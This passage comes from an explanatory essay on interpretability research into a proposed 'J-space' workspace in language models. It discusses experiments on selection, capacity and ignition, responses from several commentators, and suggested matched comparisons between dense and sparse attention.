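Repeated softmax attention can also put nearly all its weight on one item, as it does in a Hopfield network with large enough scores. In a transformer, this works only if each layer's scores depend on the previous layer's selection, which the standard design allows but doesn't require.

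Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence that feed-forward networks respond unusually strongly to the J-space. In the middle layers, a J-lens direction produced about ten times as much output from the next feed-forward network as a random direction did, while the output directions of individual neurons produced about as much as random ones. But amplification alone isn't selection, because if A and B both become ten times stronger, their ratio stays the same. The networks would also have to make the stronger one grow faster or the weaker one shrink, as the limit in the example does, and this measurement doesn't test that.

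The sharp switch may be common to transformers rather than specific to a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Janiak and colleagues, who also moved gradually from one input to another and found stable regions with sharp boundaries in the middle layers. In the country experiment, the whole vector switched, not just its J-space part. The layers may be pulling an unfamiliar blend towards the nearest input they know from training. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

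### How many contents fit at once?

One way Gurnee and colleagues measured the J-space's capacity was to rebuild each vector from more and more J-lens directions until adding another helped less than adding a random direction would. The number of directions was near zero in the first third of the model and had a median of about 25 in the middle layers. Many of those 25 can belong to one idea. For example, after the model had read only the word "shark", the J-lens picked up "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean".

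The second measurement used lists of 80 words. At each comma, Gurnee and colleagues counted the list words that ranked in the J-lens's top 25 in at least one of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far met this criterion, however long the list had become, and only one or two ranked in the top 25 in any single layer. When all the words came from one category, nearly the whole list met the criterion after the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached yet. The model seems to represent the category, which also raises the ranks of its members.

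New topics quickly displaced old ones. After eight animals, a single colour word was enough for colours to dominate and for most of the animals to disappear. In lists made of four 20-word blocks, each category stayed until the next began and was gone within a few words of the change. Individual words could remain long after the model had read them, as long as the category stayed the same. This pattern looks more like competition for limited room than fading with time.

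But the animals disappeared only from the newest positions. Each comma has its own vector, and the vectors at earlier commas are unchanged, so later positions can still read them through attention. Gurnee and colleagues, comparing the model with human working memory, also note that its room at each position is limited but its access to earlier positions isn't. In the middle layers, the top-ranked word tends to persist from one position to the next. Even when neighbouring positions agree, though, a text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 separate J-space states in every layer, not one shared competition.

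Two tasks interfere with each other only partly. When the model was told to think about two concepts at once, both could appear in the J-space, even at the same position. The model had more trouble with a multi-step arithmetic problem when it also had to keep another concept in mind, although Dehaene and colleagues call the loss moderate in their invited commentary. Instructions don't fully exclude a concept either. When the model copied a sentence after being told to ignore a concept, the concept still appeared in the J-space more often than when the prompt didn't mention it. It appeared almost as often when the prompt forbade thinking about it as when the prompt merely named it.

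### Is this ignition?

In that commentary, Dehaene and Naccache responded to a draft that was still being revised, partly because of their questions. They objected that it showed limited capacity but not abrupt, competitive entry. They suggested showing a multimodal model an image at varying contrast and checking whether the J-space switches on at a threshold while earlier layers respond in proportion to the contrast. They also asked for stimuli at the threshold, to see whether the results split into two groups across runs, and for a test in which the model does two tasks at once.

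Gurnee and colleagues then added the country experiment and the two-task test. Dehaene and Naccache acknowledge that the J-space quickly moves to an all-or-none representation of one country, but write that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". Gurnee and colleagues agree that it is unclear whether the competition they observed resembles ignition in the brain.

Unlike the proposed experiment, the added one changed the balance between two countries. The blend always contained a full country's worth of evidence, so one of them could always win. Only a test that varies the strength of a single stimulus can show whether the J-space, like the workspace, can shut out a faint stimulus when nothing competes with it. The two groups also appeared across different sentences and pairs of countries, whereas in the brain experiments the same stimulus can fall into either group from one trial to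 the next.

Dehaene and Naccache also suggested testing whether the J-space holds a content over a delay. In the version Gurnee's team devised, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of irrelevant words in between. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space impaired the model's completions when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. This fits the idea that a winning content stays in the J-space throughout the gap, but attention could also retrieve "violin" from its original position when the model needs it.

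### A set, a stream or a workspace?

In a commentary that bears more directly on exclusive selection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long separate three claims, each stronger than the last. The weakest is that some representations are privileged, meaning the model can report them and reason with them. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, in which shared mechanisms control what enters and what effects it has. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace as described by global workspace theory, connecting specialised modules and broadcasting the same content to all of them.

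They accept the first claim and find the evidence for the second suggestive but incomplete. If there is only a privileged set, some representations could be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, and the two groups might have little influence on each other. Each group might then have its own competition, or none. The exclusive selection the theory describes needs at least a stream, because a content can't keep out rivals that use a separate route.

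Some of the paper's findings point towards a stream. When the model silently works out (4+17)×2+7, the J-lens shows 17, 21, 42 and 49 in turn, so earlier contents shape later ones. A small group of attention heads also specialises in passing J-space content between positions. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off this group, the model reported a concept they had planted in its vectors 9 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. Switching off the same number of random heads had no such effect. Butlin and his co-authors point out that the heads' scores are averages, so each head might pass on only a fragment of the J-space. They also note that the J-lens is designed to find directions with broad effects on later words, so those broad effects may be little evidence that the directions belong together.

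Dehaene and Naccache think the count of 25 is probably too high, because many of the words are facets of one thought. Butlin and his co-authors warn that it could be too low, because the lens has directions only for single tokens and misses concepts that take several tokens to name. Both problems may be present at once.

Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of clearly separate modules outside the J-space, and they do not claim that language models reproduce the full architecture of the theory.

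### What holds in other models

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary and tested the method with two colleagues on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swapping J-lens directions changed the model's reports as expected, but only weakly. Instructions to hold a concept in mind had a moderate effect. The model's middle layers formed two or three overlapping bands, whereas Claude's formed one clear block. The experiments on translation and typing errors replicated, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not, possibly because of setup mistakes or because the model is weaker.

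Nanda's list of replicated experiments doesn't include the blended countries, the word lists or the two-task test, which bear most directly on exclusive selection. He is convinced that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory, but he isn't convinced by every detail of the paper's account of its structure. He also suspects that some of the results may not carry over to other models.

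His own explanation of this memory involves little exclusion. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", he argues, it looks up basketball, Chicago and other facts at that position before it is clear which will be useful. Later positions retrieve the relevant one. On this account, the memory holds many items and each query selects among them, which attention already does locally.

He also found that in Qwen, Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" tend to appear in the J-space when a sentence is ambiguous. After "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, they appeared shortly before "song" and "poem". Weakening them made the model less likely to recognise puns and rhymes. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a model may settle an ambiguity through a learned procedure, not merely by letting a stronger reading crowd out a weaker one.

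*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* adds evidence about when selection develops in models that process images. It extends the J-lens to the part of the model that reads the image, then compares what is readable there with what is readable after the model has seen a question. Different concepts can rank high for the same picture, depending on whether the question asks about an object or its colour. In a controlled training run, concepts became readable early, but reliable selection according to the question developed later. Training doesn't change the formula for attention, so this suggests that the selection is learned. However, a lower rank for the colour when the question is about the object doesn't mean that the colour has no influence, and selection that follows the question isn't the same as a contest between contents.

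### What a matched comparison would add

None of these studies compares two models that differ only in whether their attention can return zeros. Running such a pair through the country and word-list experiments would show at which layer each model settles on one country, how sharply it switches and how many unrelated words it holds at a comma. If the dense and sparse models behaved alike, the selection would probably come from depth and the feed-forward networks. If the sparse model settled earlier or held fewer words, the zeros would be contributing to the selection. Each type would need several training runs, because two softmax models with different random starting points also differ.

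DeepSeek's matched dense and sparse models are a poor choice for this test, because an 80-word list is so short that the sparse model's selector would leave nothing out. The language models that Gonçalves and colleagues trained with softmax and 1.5-entmax avoid this problem, since entmax can return zeros on inputs of any length. But these models have only 124 million parameters, which may be too few, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether small models have a comparable J-space. The lens takes little compute. Nanda notes that 10 passages work almost as well as the original thousand, and his team used four to build a lens for a model of nearly 400 billion parameters in about an hour.

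A second test could separate the contributions of attention and the feed-forward networks within a single model. Researchers could record the attention weights for an unambiguous sentence, hold them fixed while feeding in the blended countries, and see whether the sharp switch remains. Gurnee and colleagues do something similar when they compute a version of their lens with the attention patterns frozen, to separate the information a head moves from the positions it attends to. If the switch remained, changes in the attention weights could not be its cause, whether or not any weights were zero. If it disappeared, the switch would depend partly on changes in which positions the model attends to, and exact zeros might then matter.
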